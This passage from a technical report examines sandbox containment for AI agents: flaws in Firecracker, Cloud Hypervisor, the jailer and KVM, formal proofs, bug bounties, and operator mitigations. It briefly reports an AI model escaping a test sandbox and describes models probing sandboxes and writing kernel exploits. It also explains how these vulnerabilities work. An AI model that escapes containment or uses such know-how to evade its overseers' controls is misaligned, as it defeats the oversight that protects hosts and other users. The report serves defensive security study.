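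Cloud Hypervisor's seccomp filter would have done little to prevent the corruption, because the kernel was carrying out disk operations that the VMM is allowed to request. The filter also doesn't check each operation queued through io_uring. After gaining control of the disk thread, an attacker might have been able to queue operations that the filter would refuse as ordinary system calls, unless the VMM had restricted the queue beforehand.

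Regular runs of Cloud Hypervisor's disk fuzz target might not have detected the flaw even if they had reached it. A sanitizer compiled into the VMM checks the VMM's own memory accesses, but here the kernel made the bad access. An added check that no two pending requests share a number would have caught the mistake as soon as the fuzzer repeated a number, without needing the right timing.

### New features and the small device set

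Both memory errors were in features that make a VMM faster without adding a device. The PCI transport is a second way to reach Firecracker's existing disk and network card, so it increases the amount of code a guest can reach without changing the number of devices. Firecracker grew from 50,000 lines of code in 2020 to 85,000 by 2026, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, though the two counts may have used different methods.

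New code has also had less scrutiny. Customers and researchers have tested Firecracker's default transport for years, but that testing is little evidence about the safety of an alternative added much later. Operators can avoid some of the new code by leaving optional features off. This was enough to avoid the PCI flaw, but Cloud Hypervisor's users would have had to turn off a default setting.

Security updates can include new features. Cloud Hypervisor released the disk fix in version 52.0 together with support for running encrypted guests on AMD processors under KVM. Operators who wanted only the fix could install version 51.2. Firecracker's developers likewise fixed the PCI flaw in both 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. Operators are safer with a VMM whose developers maintain an older series in this way, because they can install a fix quickly without trusting a new feature.

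### A file mistake in the jailer

CVE-2026-1386 was a flaw in how the jailer handled symbolic links, not a memory error. A symbolic link is a file that points to another path, and a program that opens the link normally gets the file at that path. The jailer writes files as root while it prepares a microVM's directory. As Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1386* describes, a host user who could write to a directory prepared in advance could place a link there. When the jailer started, it followed the link and overwrote a file elsewhere on the host.

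AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) lists Firecracker versions up to 1.13.1 and version 1.14.0 as affected, and credits an unnamed independent researcher. The flaw did not affect AWS's own services because they restrict access to the host and to the jailer's folder. AWS advised operators who could not upgrade to do the same.

The flaw was in the jailer, the program meant to limit the damage from a compromised VMM. Because the jailer starts as root, a mistake in it can do more damage than a mistake in the VMM. The seccomp filter offered no protection because it was not yet in force. Rust's memory safety didn't help either, because the jailer made a valid write to the wrong file.

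Andronchik and Lokhmakov class this flaw as an escape, but that is misleading because code in a guest can't access the jailer's directories. The flaw could have helped an attacker who had already taken control of a VMM, if the operator reused that VMM's directory. Versions 1.13.0, 1.13.1 and 1.14.0 had both Firecracker flaws, but even then the filter might have prevented the attack, because creating a link requires a system call that a VMM has little need for.

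A fuzzer that imitates a hostile guest would never have found this flaw, because its cause is on the host before the guest exists. A test would have caught it by filling the directory with links and then checking whether the jailer had changed any file outside that directory.

### What the Kani proofs cover

A fuzzer tries some inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input that its assumptions allow. AWS has applied this stronger method to parts of Firecracker with Kani, an open-source checker that its engineers developed. Delmas and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, describe how it works:

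1. An engineer writes a proof harness, which resembles an ordinary test except that its inputs stand for every possible value.
2. The engineer adds any assumptions about the inputs, for example that two numbers are both positive.
3. Kani replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, and adds a check that the loop would have ended by then.
4. It translates the program and its checks into a logical formula, which is true only if the program runs as written and at least one check fails.
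5. A solver looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they are an input that triggers a bug. If it proves that none exist, all the checks hold for every input that the assumptions allow.

Kani adds many of these checks automatically, including those for invalid pointers, out-of-range array indexes, arithmetic overflow and panics. An optional check covers reads of uninitialized memory.

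One harness checks a function in the rate limiter, which caps how fast a guest can use its disk and network. The function finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers in a loop that runs at most 93 times. Kani could cover every possible input by checking 94 copies of the loop, but the solver did not finish within an hour. Delmas and colleagues then replaced the copies with an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop runs, and the solver passed all 202 checks in 0.54 seconds. But it could not confirm automatically that the result divides both numbers, so they proved only that the result is greater than zero. A successful proof can therefore establish much less than a reader might expect from the function's name.

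The work on Firecracker began with a check of one virtio rule in the code that parses a guest's disk requests, described in a Kani (2022) blog post. The post presented the check as an addition to Firecracker's existing defences, including fuzzing, which supports the suspicion that AWS fuzzes Firecracker privately. A second post, Kani (2023), reported 27 harnesses for the rate limiter and the virtio transport layer. By 2026 the harnesses ran on every change to Firecracker's code. Across several projects, Delmas and colleagues report eleven bugs that testing and fuzzing had missed.

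The PCI flaw was in a virtio transport, the kind of code that the 2023 proofs addressed. However, Firecracker was at about version 1.4 that year, and the flaw affects only versions from 1.13.0 on. Engineers may have written proof harnesses for the PCI transport since then, but no sound proof can have shown that queue access is safe after a guest rewrites the registers of a running device, because the released code was unsafe in that case.

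A proof can also succeed on flawed code if it rests on a wrong assumption. For example, an engineer could easily assume that a queue's settings stay fixed once a device has started, since well-behaved drivers don't change them. Delmas and colleagues warn that engineers must review assumptions as carefully as the code, because any proof succeeds under an assumption that can never be true. Kani also checks one harness at a time rather than the whole program, so errors can remain in how two proven parts interact.

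The published accounts mention no proofs for the jailer. Kani's automatic checks would not have caught the link mistake anyway, because they do not cover where a file path leads. Cloud Hypervisor is not among the projects that Delmas and colleagues list as running Kani on every change. A harness for its disk code would need a model of the kernel in which requests can finish in any order. If the model always finished them in arrival order, the proof could succeed on the flawed code.

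### Proofs for C code and for agent frameworks

*Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) proposes checking sandbox code for arithmetic errors before anyone puts a powerful AI model inside. Blain's company develops COBALT, a tool for these checks. It translates each arithmetic operation it finds in C and C++ source code into a formula, then uses the Z3 solver to look for inputs that make the result overflow.

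Suppose a program needs memory for n items of 16 bytes each and stores the total size as a 32-bit number. If n is 2^28, the total is 2^32, which is too large for 32 bits and wraps round to zero. The program then reserves too little memory, and later writes run past the end of it. If the program first rejects any n above 2^28 − 1, the largest total is 2^32 − 16, which fits. Z3 can prove that no permitted n causes an overflow.

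This proves only that one arithmetic operation is safe for the inputs in the formula. The formula leaves out the surrounding code, so an overflow that COBALT reports may be impossible in the full program. Blain tested COBALT on two NASA flight-software frameworks, an encryption library and a messaging server, none of which is a sandbox or a VMM. The encryption library's developers confirmed and fixed one finding but found no security impact.

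COBALT would not have found any of the three CVEs. It doesn't read Rust, and the public descriptions attribute none of them to an arithmetic overflow. KVM, which is written in C, would be a more natural target, but Blain did not test it. Blain wrote the proposal after an Anthropic model escaped from a test sandbox in April 2026. Anthropic had not said what kind of flaw the model used, so the escape is not evidence for or against the tool.

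*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) is about a different layer, the agent framework, which is the program that receives a model's requested actions and carries them out. Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a small framework, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Their proof treats the model as a function that may return any action of the permitted types, so the result doesn't depend on the model's capabilities or intentions.

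A proof shows that PocketFlow produces only effects that its policy permits, whatever actions it receives. The proof compares the framework with a simpler abstract version that obeys the policy. The two start in matching states. Each step of the framework matches a step of the abstract version, and the two steps lead to matching states again. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the real one. By induction, the framework obeys the policy for any sequence of actions.

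The guarantee holds only if everything the agent does to the outside world goes through the framework. Users also have to trust the policy, Dafny, and the connection between the events in the proof and their real effects. Moon and Varshney exclude the sandbox, kernel and hardware from the guarantee and recommend a sandbox as a further layer.

The first requirement is a problem for agents that run code. If the policy permits the action "run this command", the proof shows only that the framework started the command in line with the policy. The program could then attack the virtual disk without sending the framework another request. Only the microVM limits what the program can do, so for a coding agent the proof depends on containment and can't replace it. The proof also covered none of the code that contained the three flaws.

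Moon and Varshney describe sandboxes such as Firecracker as audited but not formally verified. This is true of Firecracker as a whole, although Kani has proved properties of some of its parts.

### Comparing CVE counts

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the CVEs that each sandbox engine received in the two years to 20 May 2026:

| Engine | CVEs | Classed as actual or potential escapes | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
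| runc | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are too small to show which engines have flaws more often. If runc and Firecracker had the same underlying rate, their six CVEs would still split 4 to 2 or more unevenly 69% of the time. If Firecracker and libkrun had the same rate, one of them would have both of their two CVEs half the time. The kinds of flaw are more informative. All four of runc's CVEs were escapes, and three of them came from mistakes in how it sets up the container's file system. The same type of error had caused at least three earlier runc CVEs.

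Libkrun has no recorded CVEs, but it is unlikely to be free of bugs, since it has about 72,000 lines of Rust compared with Firecracker's 85,000. Either nobody has looked hard for flaws, or its developers fixed them without requesting CVE numbers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the first is more likely, because they found no public fuzzing and no academic study of libkrun. It also gets far less attention, with 2,100 GitHub stars to Firecracker's 34,200. They therefore leave libkrun out of their ranking and call its safety unmeasured.

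CVE counts also depend on what each project includes. Firecracker's count includes a CVE for its jailer, a second layer of defence. microsandbox, which uses libkrun, has no such layer by default and so can't have a flaw in it. Choosing between them by CVE count would penalise Firecracker for its extra protection.

Severity scores are uncertain too. For Cloud Hypervisor's disk-image flaw, one official record gives 7.2 out of 10 and another gives 9.1. The scoring differs only on whether the attacker needs local access or can attack over a network.

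Both VMMs' records looked better before 2026. Andronchik and Lokhmakov describe Firecracker's two flaws of that year as its first escapes, although their own list includes an earlier potential escape through vsock, a direct connection between guest and host. They suggest that Cloud Hypervisor may have a cluster of flaws because more people were looking for them. This would fit the three cases here, since an AI company, an independent researcher and another project's security team reported them. If so, libkrun's count of known flaws could rise quickly once similar people examine it.

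The table also leaves out the host's kernel, which every microVM depends on. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found about 3,500 Linux kernel CVEs in the same two years, most of which a guest could never reach. Januscape, a flaw in KVM's own code, shows that a microVM's guest can use a flaw in the host's kernel even if the VMM has none. Andronchik and Lokhmakov wrongly assume that the guest needs a flaw in both.

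## Three KVM escapes in the summer of 2026

Between June and August 2026, security researcher Hyunwoo Kim published three flaws that could let a hostile guest attack the host's kernel directly. All three were in KVM, so an attacker did not need a bug in Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor or QEMU. In the earlier calculation they belong to G, the route that no restriction on the VMM can block.

Public examples of such escapes had been scarce. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero, described what was probably the first public KVM escape that didn't rely on a flaw in a program such as QEMU. The KVM flaw it used had been exploitable for only about five months, so Wilhelm expected most real hosts to be unaffected, but the flaws Kim described were older.

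| Flaw | Part of KVM | In Linux since | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape, CVE-2026-46316 | Interrupt emulation on Arm | 2024 | June 2026 |
| Januscape, CVE-2026-53359 | Shadow paging on Intel and AMD | 2010 | 6 July 2026 |
| Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561 | Shadow paging on Intel and AMD | 2020 | 6 August 2026 |

### ITScape and the Arm interrupt controller

An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor stop and attend to something, such as an arriving packet. On Arm machines, a component called the Interrupt Translation Service (ITS) turns messages from devices into interrupts for a particular processor core. KVM gives a guest a simulated ITS, which runs inside the host's kernel.

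KVM keeps a cache of recent translations. Each interrupt's record has a reference count, the number of places still using it, and the kernel frees the record when the count reaches zero. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-46316* (2026), the public record of the flaw, several different guest actions made KVM empty this cache, and nothing prevented two of them from running at once. Both could then drop the cache's single reference to the same entry, so the kernel freed a record that KVM was still using. In this kind of bug, called a use-after-free, the kernel soon reuses the freed memory, and code that still holds the old address reads or changes whatever is there now.

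Races, which are flaws that depend on the timing of two operations, are often hard to exploit because the attacker controls only one of them. Here the guest controlled both, using two of its own virtual processors, and could keep trying. A small fix makes KVM give up the reference only in the thread that removed the entry.

The kernel's developers scored ITScape 9.3 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46316* gives it 7.0 and lists instability or denial of service as the main effect. The scores differ partly because Red Hat treated the damage as staying within one security boundary, while the kernel's developers counted the crossing from guest to host. An administrator who ranked patches by Red Hat's description could easily have postponed this fix.

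### What shadow page tables are for

Today's processors translate a guest's addresses in two steps, but older ones could do only one. KVM therefore combined both steps in a single set of tables for each guest, called shadow page tables, and updated them whenever the guest changed its own page tables. Once processors gained second-stage tables, which Intel calls EPT and AMD calls NPT, KVM no longer needed shadow page tables for ordinary guests.

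Nested virtualization brings shadow page tables back. When a guest runs its own virtual machine, called the inner guest, the inner guest's memory addresses must be translated through three sets of page tables: the inner guest's own, those the guest wrote for it, and the host's tables for the guest. The processor can translate through only two, so KVM merges the second and third into a shadow table.

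Suppose the guest's table maps the inner guest's page 5 to the guest's page 40, and the host's table maps page 40 to page 900 of physical memory. KVM writes a shadow entry that maps 5 directly to 900. If the guest then maps page 5 to its page 41, KVM has to remove the old entry. If the host takes page 900 back, KVM has to find every shadow entry that still points there, so it keeps a reverse map, which lists the shadow entries that depend on each of the guest's pages. A mistake in these records can leave KVM with a pointer to memory that the kernel has already freed.

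All of this happens in the host's kernel, and KVM works from tables that a hostile guest writes and can rewrite at any moment.

### Januscape and Zapscape

KVM stores shadow entries in dedicated pages and reuses those pages where it can. Before the fix, it chose a page to reuse by comparing memory addresses without checking the page's type, even though two pages can cover the same address and serve different purposes (The Hacker News, 2026). As a result, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-53359 Detail*, KVM recorded an entry in the reverse map under one address and later looked for it under another, so the entry remained after the kernel had freed the page it pointed into.

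In most cases the kernel detects that its records are inconsistent and halts, which takes down every guest on the machine. Kim's public demonstration causes this kind of crash. Kim also reports an unpublished exploit that runs code as root on the host. Paolo Bonzini, who maintains KVM, fixed the flaw with one line that compares the type as well as the address.

According to the kernel's notice, an earlier patch repaired a very similar mismatch but left this one open. That patch was apparently the May fix for CVE-2026-46113.

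Zapscape is a bug in which KVM did two operations in the wrong order. When the inner guest uses an address that has no shadow entry, KVM has to add one. Before the patch, KVM checked that the top-level table, the root, was still valid, and then deleted old shadow pages if it was short of room. That deletion could invalidate the root, but KVM continued anyway, and according to The Hacker News (2026), it could free pages that its own lists still pointed to. The patch moves the check to after the deletion and makes KVM start again if the root is no longer valid.

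Kim reported Zapscape to the kernel's security team on 11 July, five days after Januscape became public. The published demonstration runs a command as root on an AMD host, though Kim says it would need adapting to work in a real cloud. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561* again mentions only instability or denial of service.

### Which microVMs were exposed

A guest could use the two x86 flaws (those on Intel and AMD processors) only under these conditions:

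- The host ran an unpatched kernel.
- The attacker controlled the guest's kernel.
- The host let the guest use the processor's virtualization features.

Zapscape had a further condition on Intel machines. The host had to offer the guest second-stage tables of both four and five levels.

An agent with root in its microVM usually meets the second condition, so exposure depended mostly on the third. Firecracker does not offer its guests virtualization features, according to *Running VMs Inside Playground VMs (Nested Virtualization)*, part of the documentation for iximiuz Labs, a service that gives engineers practice machines. The service uses Firecracker by default but lets customers switch to Cloud Hypervisor when they need nested virtualization, which it says comes with "a slightly larger attack surface". Januscape suggests the increase is more than slight. Arrakis also met the third condition,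 since its guests had a working KVM device when Andronchik and Lokhmakov probed them.

ITScape needs an Arm host with a faulty kernel and a guest with an emulated ITS, but it doesn't need nested virtualization. Nanos (2026), in *When the bug is real but the path isn't*, tested several VMMs and found that QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor 41.0.0, and Firecracker 1.13.0 and later create an ITS. Firecracker 1.12.1 and earlier have no code for it. The developers added the ITS because the new PCI transport needs it, but Firecracker creates it even when PCI is off, and Nanos found no mention of it in the changelog. Operators who left PCI off avoided the memory error in Firecracker's PCI code but still exposed the extra kernel code to their guests.

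| Deployment on an unpatched host | ITScape (Arm hosts) | Januscape and Zapscape (Intel and AMD hosts) |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker up to 1.12.1 | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Firecracker 1.13.0 and later | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Cloud Hypervisor with nested virtualization on | Exposed | Exposed |

A Firecracker microVM that is "not exposed" can't launch the attack itself, but an escape by a guest with nested virtualization on the same machine still reaches it. For this reason, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* warned in July that any x86 virtual machine on an Intel server supporting nested virtualization was potentially exposed, whether or not it used the feature.

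Many small operators run microVMs inside a rented cloud machine, which works only if the cloud provider offers nested virtualization. Amazon began to offer it on ordinary rented machines in February 2026, according to sjramblings' *AWS Finally Launches Nested Virtualisation on EC2* (2026). Before that, customers had to rent a whole physical server. An agent in the microVM (the inner guest) would have to break out and take over the kernel of the rented machine (the guest) before it could try Januscape on the provider's host. However, other tenants with such machines already control their own kernels, so they can skip that first step.

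A kernel's version number doesn't reliably show whether it is vulnerable. MITRE's record lists Linux 6.10 as the first version with the ITScape flaw, but it also lists Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 as affected, even though that system uses the much older 5.14 kernel. Red Hat had evidently copied the newer code into its kernel. Suppliers also copy fixes into older kernels, so an administrator has to look for the patch in the supplier's changelog.

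### What a perfect filter would have changed

The two x86 flaws were in code that KVM runs while executing a guest. A seccomp filter doesn't check what that code does, so even a filter with no unnecessary entries would have let the attack through.

ITScape is a partial exception. Urunc's filter blocks the VMM's request for KVM to create an ITS, so the guest has none to attack. When Nanos removed the filter to check that it was responsible, the ITS became reachable. The filter can't read the type of device requested, because the VMM passes it in a structure in memory. Presumably urunc blocks every such request, or loads the filter after KVM has created the devices that the guest needs. A filter can therefore sometimes limit which parts of KVM exist for a guest, but it can't control how the guest uses them. Nanos also notes that a single configuration change would remove this protection.

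The filter also matters for a second way to exploit Januscape. The Hacker News reports that the flaw lets an ordinary user on the host become root if they can open the KVM device, as all users can on some Red Hat systems. A compromised Firecracker process can open the device because it has to be in the process's jail. In principle, the process could start a new guest with nested virtualization and attack from there, unless its filter blocks the commands for creating a guest.

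*Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026), published by Ubuntu's developer Canonical, says that unprivileged containers are no cause for concern because they can't start virtual machines with KVM, but that privileged containers may be able to. Daytona's containers run in privileged mode.

### Why years of fuzzing missed them

Syzkaller continuously tests the Linux kernel, with sanitizers that report this kind of memory error. Public explanations of why the flaws survived are brief. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that the shadow-paging code went 16 years with minimal review because nested virtualization is optional. That accounts for the lack of human attention, but not for why fuzzing missed the flaws. The flaws themselves suggest more specific reasons.

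The Januscape bug was a missing comparison. KVM ran the same lines whether it reused the right type of page or the wrong one, so the triggering input would have given a coverage-guided fuzzer no new coverage to build on. The damage also appeared later, when KVM cleaned up, and Kim's demonstration takes seconds to minutes of repeated attempts, far longer than a fuzzer like HyperPill spends on one input before it resets the machine.

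Zapscape appears only when KVM runs short of room for shadow pages. A small test guest that is reset to its freshly booted state every fraction of a second will hardly ever use enough shadow pages to trigger the bug. ITScape needs two virtual processors acting at the same moment, but NecoFuzz, for example, gives its test guest only one.

If these guesses are right, testing missed the flaws because it failed to generate inputs that triggered them, since a sanitizer would have reported each flaw soon after it was triggered. Testers could give the test guest several processors, let it run longer between resets, and lower KVM's limit on shadow pages so that KVM often runs short of them. They could also record which types of page KVM reuses, so that an unusual pairing of types counts as new behaviour even when it runs code the tests have already covered.

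KVM may contain more such flaws than those Kim found. Lutra Security lists another use-after-free race in the same Arm interrupt code, and this race also requires a guest with several processors. Krell expects automated analysis with AI to find more 10- to 15-year-old flaws within 12 to 18 months.

### Google's prize for a KVM escape

Since June 2024, Google has run kvmCTF, a contest that pays people to break out of a KVM guest. It provides a different kind of evidence because human attackers choose their own methods. According to Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024), a participant books a time slot, logs in to the only guest on a physical server and tries to attack the host. A successful attack gives access to a "flag", a piece of data that proves what the attack achieved.

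| What the attacker achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full escape | $250,000 |
| Writing to any chosen host memory | $100,000 |
| Reading any chosen host memory | $50,000 |
| Writing at an offset from a fixed place in host memory | $50,000 |
| Crashing or disabling the host | $20,000 |
| Reading at an offset from a fixed place in host memory | $10,000 |

Only previously unknown flaws in KVM itself qualify. Participants give Google the details after the public fix is out, so that Google learns of the flaw at the same time as everyone else. Dark Reading notes that flaws in QEMU and attacks that start on the host earn nothing. Google also excludes hardware attacks. A flaw in the host's networking code, such as PwnEscape, would not qualify.

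Kim entered Januscape in the contest, and Google paid the full $250,000, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Since Januscape needs nested virtualization, the contest's host machine must have offered it to the guest.

A paid prize proves that an escape from that configuration existed, but an unclaimed prize is much harder to interpret. Januscape had been in KVM for almost fourteen years when the contest opened, so anyone who took the unclaimed top prize as proof of safety before Kim's entry would have been wrong.

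How much the unclaimed prize shows about KVM's security depends on the number of serious attempts, which outsiders don't know. Suppose ten skilled researchers had each tried for months and failed. By the reasoning used for fuzzing, the 95% upper bound on the chance q that such an attempt succeeds comes from (1 − q)^10 = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 26%. Ten failures would therefore be consistent with one attempt in four succeeding. If nobody had tried, the unclaimed prize would be no evidence of KVM's security.

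The money on offer affects how many people try to find an escape. A 10% chance at the top prize is worth $25,000, which may not pay for months of expert work. Someone who finds an escape can also sell it elsewhere. When a later microVM escape earned its finder $50,000, an engineer quoted in Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) guessed that it would have fetched $1 million underground. A large unclaimed prize is therefore some evidence that escapes are expensive to find, but it doesn't rule out that an attacker with a bigger budget already has one.

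The contest avoids two weaknesses of fuzzing. Participants can read the source code and reason about it, as real attackers do. The flag also tests containment directly, so a silent leak of host memory counts even if nothing crashes. Google also offers a host with KASAN enabled, where a sanitizer report is enough to win some of the smaller rewards.

### What operators changed

The strongest immediate measure was to turn off nested virtualization. On the day Januscape became public, Talos Linux, an operating system for server clusters, had no release with a fixed kernel. Cozystack, whose platform runs on Talos, told users in *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) to disable the feature at boot immediately, because that was the only mitigation available. In *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026), it later told them to undo this and install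 the new kernel.

Other suppliers also took time to ship fixes. The Januscape fix entered the main Linux source code on 19 June and reached the stable versions on 4 July. Kim disclosed the vulnerability two days later. On 11 July Arnold still listed a fix as pending for all seven Ubuntu releases in the advisory. For more than two weeks before the disclosure, an attacker who watched kernel changes could have studied the fix while nearly every host remained vulnerable. Zapscape's fix was public for 16 days before that vulnerability was disclosed, and Debian's three most recent stable releases were all still vulnerable on the day of disclosure.

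Google patched its cloud hosts while they were running, so customers did not have to restart anything. It reported no sign that anyone had used Januscape or Zapscape against its cloud. VirtFusion's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* notes that a new kernel takes effect only after a reboot, so operators without live patching had to restart every physical server.

Turning nested virtualization off breaks any guest that uses it, and operators often don't know which ones do. VEXXHOST's *Detecting Nested Virtualization Usage on KVM Hosts After CVE-2026-53359* says that a host's settings show only which guests could use the feature. The cloud company released a small tool that reports which guests have used it. A company that runs agents in Firecracker on its own servers can turn the feature off more easily, since its microVMs don't get it anyway. A company that rents cloud machines for its microVMs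 doesn't have that option, because it needs the provider to leave nested virtualization on.

The switch has to be on the host. EGI (2026), which coordinates computing for European research, also gave commands that stop a virtual machine from loading KVM in its own kernel. These commands protect the virtual machine from its ordinary users, but an agent with root inside it could reverse them.

In November another KVM flaw, CVE-2026-99312, affected hosts with AMD processors. KVM kept a pointer to a nested page table after a reset, which let an attacker in a guest read and change the host's memory, including that of other guests. Distributions had no fixed kernels ready, so the Czech report *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD*, from Root.cz, advised administrators to turn off nested virtualization until they did.

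## PwnEscape and the Vercel sandbox challenge

The host's kernel processes a guest's data in its networking code as well as in KVM. In the summer of 2026, a public contest led Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai to a flaw in the networking code, which Yibelo named PwnEscape. Vercel, a cloud company that runs AI agents' code in Firecracker microVMs, ran the contest and offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break out of its sandbox.

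### What Vercel paid for

Vercel (2026) ran the challenge from 18 August to 1 September on HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward people who report security flaws. The largest reward for one report was $50,000, for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data, so using up the prize money would have taken at least twenty reports.

Vercel's microVMs run on bare-metal EC2 hosts, which are whole physical servers rented from Amazon. Inside each microVM, a Linux container runs the customer's code. Vercel doesn't count that container as a security boundary, so breaking out of it into the guest earned nothing in the challenge. Vercel says it assumes the attacker fully controls the guest's kernel, the same assumption as in the containment claim.

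The rules set two separate goals:

- For the compute goal, a researcher had to get from the microVM to the host, or read, change or crash another customer's sandbox.
- For the network goal, a researcher had to defeat the firewall that Vercel runs on the host, for example by reaching a forbidden address or obtaining the secret keys that the firewall adds to outgoing requests.

Vercel paid only for live demonstrations, so a researcher who found suspicious code but could not use it to break the sandbox would have earned nothing.

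### What outside attackers add to an audit

Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, presented the challenge as a response to recent tests in which AI agents had broken out of their sandboxes, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. Vercel's chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, had already tested the sandbox with an open-weight model that had no safeguards. The model mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to try out its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, but it did not escape.

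Yibelo's team attacked the same product with a different model and found a way to read the host's memory. If Vercel had stopped after its own test, one model's failure would have looked like evidence that the sandbox was safe. A failed search is mainly evidence about the searcher, so it matters that a public bounty brings in people whose tools and habits differ from those of the company's staff.

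A bounty can also cover code that an auditor would leave out. Auditors usually start with a list of components, such as the VMM, its filter and its devices. Vercel's rules instead let researchers use any flaw that led out of the guest, including flaws in code that neither Vercel nor Firecracker's developers had written. Google's kvmCTF contest, by contrast, accepts only flaws in KVM. Researchers in Vercel's challenge also attacked the running service, with its actual kernel and firewall, whereas an audit of source code can miss ways the installation differs from the design.

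An audit records what it covered better than a bounty does. After a bounty closes, the company knows which reports arrived but not how many people, if any, studied the disk device. Some people may also have found a flaw and not reported it. Yibelo told Cybernews that many talented hackers don't bother to report bugs. Several engineers thought $50,000 was far too little for a flaw that affected much of the cloud industry, and Ubl proposed a shared fund to reward such discoveries.

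### A flaw in the host's network code

Rauch first announced the discovery as a "KVM zero day", meaning an unpatched flaw in KVM. The flaw, CVE-2026-99999, was actually in the host kernel's IPv4 code, which processes guests' packets after they arrive through the TAP device. Turning off nested virtualization, the best quick protection against Januscape, therefore did not protect against PwnEscape.

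The flaw involved checksums, which are numbers computed from a packet's contents so that the receiver can detect damage in transit. To save work, a guest can leave this calculation to the host and attach instructions for it to the packet. The VMM hands both to the TAP device. While carrying out the instructions, the host kernel could change a part of the packet that it had already checked and then rely on the old check. iTnews quotes Yibelo as saying that "different parts of Linux were allowed to trust different versions of the same packet."

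As a result, packets leaving the host carried pieces of the host's memory. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that each packet leaked about 32 bytes. At a hypothetical rate of 10,000 such packets a second, the leak would exceed a gigabyte an hour, though much of it would probably be repeated or useless data. Firecracker's limit on a guest's network traffic would slow the leak but not stop it.

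Gerke reports that kernel developers traced the flaw to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008, ten years before Firecracker. AWS listed versions 4.4 to 6.18 as affected. Kernel developers also had to fix 7.2, so the AWS list probably covers only the kernels that Amazon supports.

None of the evidence described so far would probably have revealed the flaw. Firecracker's seccomp filter has to let the VMM write to the TAP device. The Kani proofs cover parts of Firecracker, and Firecracker behaved as designed. The device fuzzers tested VMMs for faults, and NecoFuzz tested KVM's nested virtualization code.

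Even a fuzzer aimed at the right code might have missed the leak. The extra bytes were outside the packet's data but may have been inside the memory the kernel had reserved for the packet. If so, KASAN, the kernel's memory sanitizer, would not have reported an error. A tester could catch such leaks by checking that every byte in an outgoing packet came from the guest or from a field the kernel is meant to fill in.

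The case also weakens the argument by Agache and colleagues that a VMM can rely on Linux because it mostly uses long-established kernel code. Virtual machines often leave checksums to the host, so this feature had been in ordinary use for years. However, non-malicious guests never send the instructions that exposed the mistake, so that use did little to test for it.

The fix makes the kernel drop packets whose checksum instructions would alter the IPv4 header. Michael S. Tsirkin, the developer responsible for it, called it an additional safeguard and said a fuller check of guests' instructions would follow. Yibelo suspects other parts of the network code make the same mistake, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*. If so, a VMM that checked or refused a guest's checksum instructions would protect the host better than repairing kernel functions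 one at a time.

Guests can sometimes exploit other flaws in the host's network code too. In October 2026 kernel developers fixed CVE-2026-98432, a use-after-free in the code that sets up TCP connections over IPv4. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote a working exploit that gains root on servers accepting multipath TCP, a variant that spreads one connection over several network paths. The attacker needs only network access to such a server, which a guest could have if it can connect to a service on its own host. Programs written in recent versions of Go accept multipath connections by default if the kernel allows them. Operators can reduce this risk by blocking guests' connections to host services and turning multipath TCP off.

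### Where the researchers got root

According to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, the researchers showed only a leak of host memory on Vercel's production hosts and gained root on their own laboratory machines. Their tests also crashed a server and all its virtual machines. The first reports, by contrast, described a complete escape from Vercel's sandbox. Cybernews quoted the bounty notice, which covered a route from microVM to host that would let an attacker read, change and run code in other customers' sandboxes.

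The top reward is consistent with the narrower account, because Vercel offered it for reading or changing another customer's data. The containment claim covers reading the host's memory, which can hold the data of every guest on the machine, so the leak alone contradicts the claim.

The later demonstration against Firecracker used version 1.16.1, run directly as root without the jailer. iTnews notes that operators are not meant to run Firecracker this way in production, but some self-hosted products come close, including the E2B installation that Andronchik and Lokhmakov audited.

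AWS said that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected. This is compatible with a leak on Vercel's hosts, which Vercel rents from EC2, because AWS's statement covers the kernels that Amazon runs. Customers who rent bare-metal servers supply the operating system and are responsible for the host kernel. Amazon's own Linux distribution also needed a patch, which Amazon has since shipped.

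The Linux kernel's CVE team scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, assuming the attacker needs no privileges inside the guest. Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE assumed the attacker needs some privileges and scored it 8.8. The difference doesn't matter to an operator who already expects a hostile agent to have root in its microVM.

### Whether the jailer would have helped

The jailer and the filter could not have prevented the memory leak. Firecracker sends a guest's packets to the TAP device whether or not it is jailed, and the same kernel IPv4 code then processes them, even if the jailer has placed Firecracker in its own network namespace. Vercel's firewall, which was there to protect the network boundary, did not prevent the leak either, because the host has to receive a packet before any rule can refuse it. A microVM with no network card would have avoided the problem, but one whose firewall blocks every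 destination may not.

At the end of the Firecracker demonstration, the attacker's code ran inside the Firecracker process. That process ran as root, so the attacker immediately had root on the host. Under the jailer, the same code would have run as an unprivileged user with access to few files and few system calls. That might have stopped someone who had copied a published exploit without understanding it.

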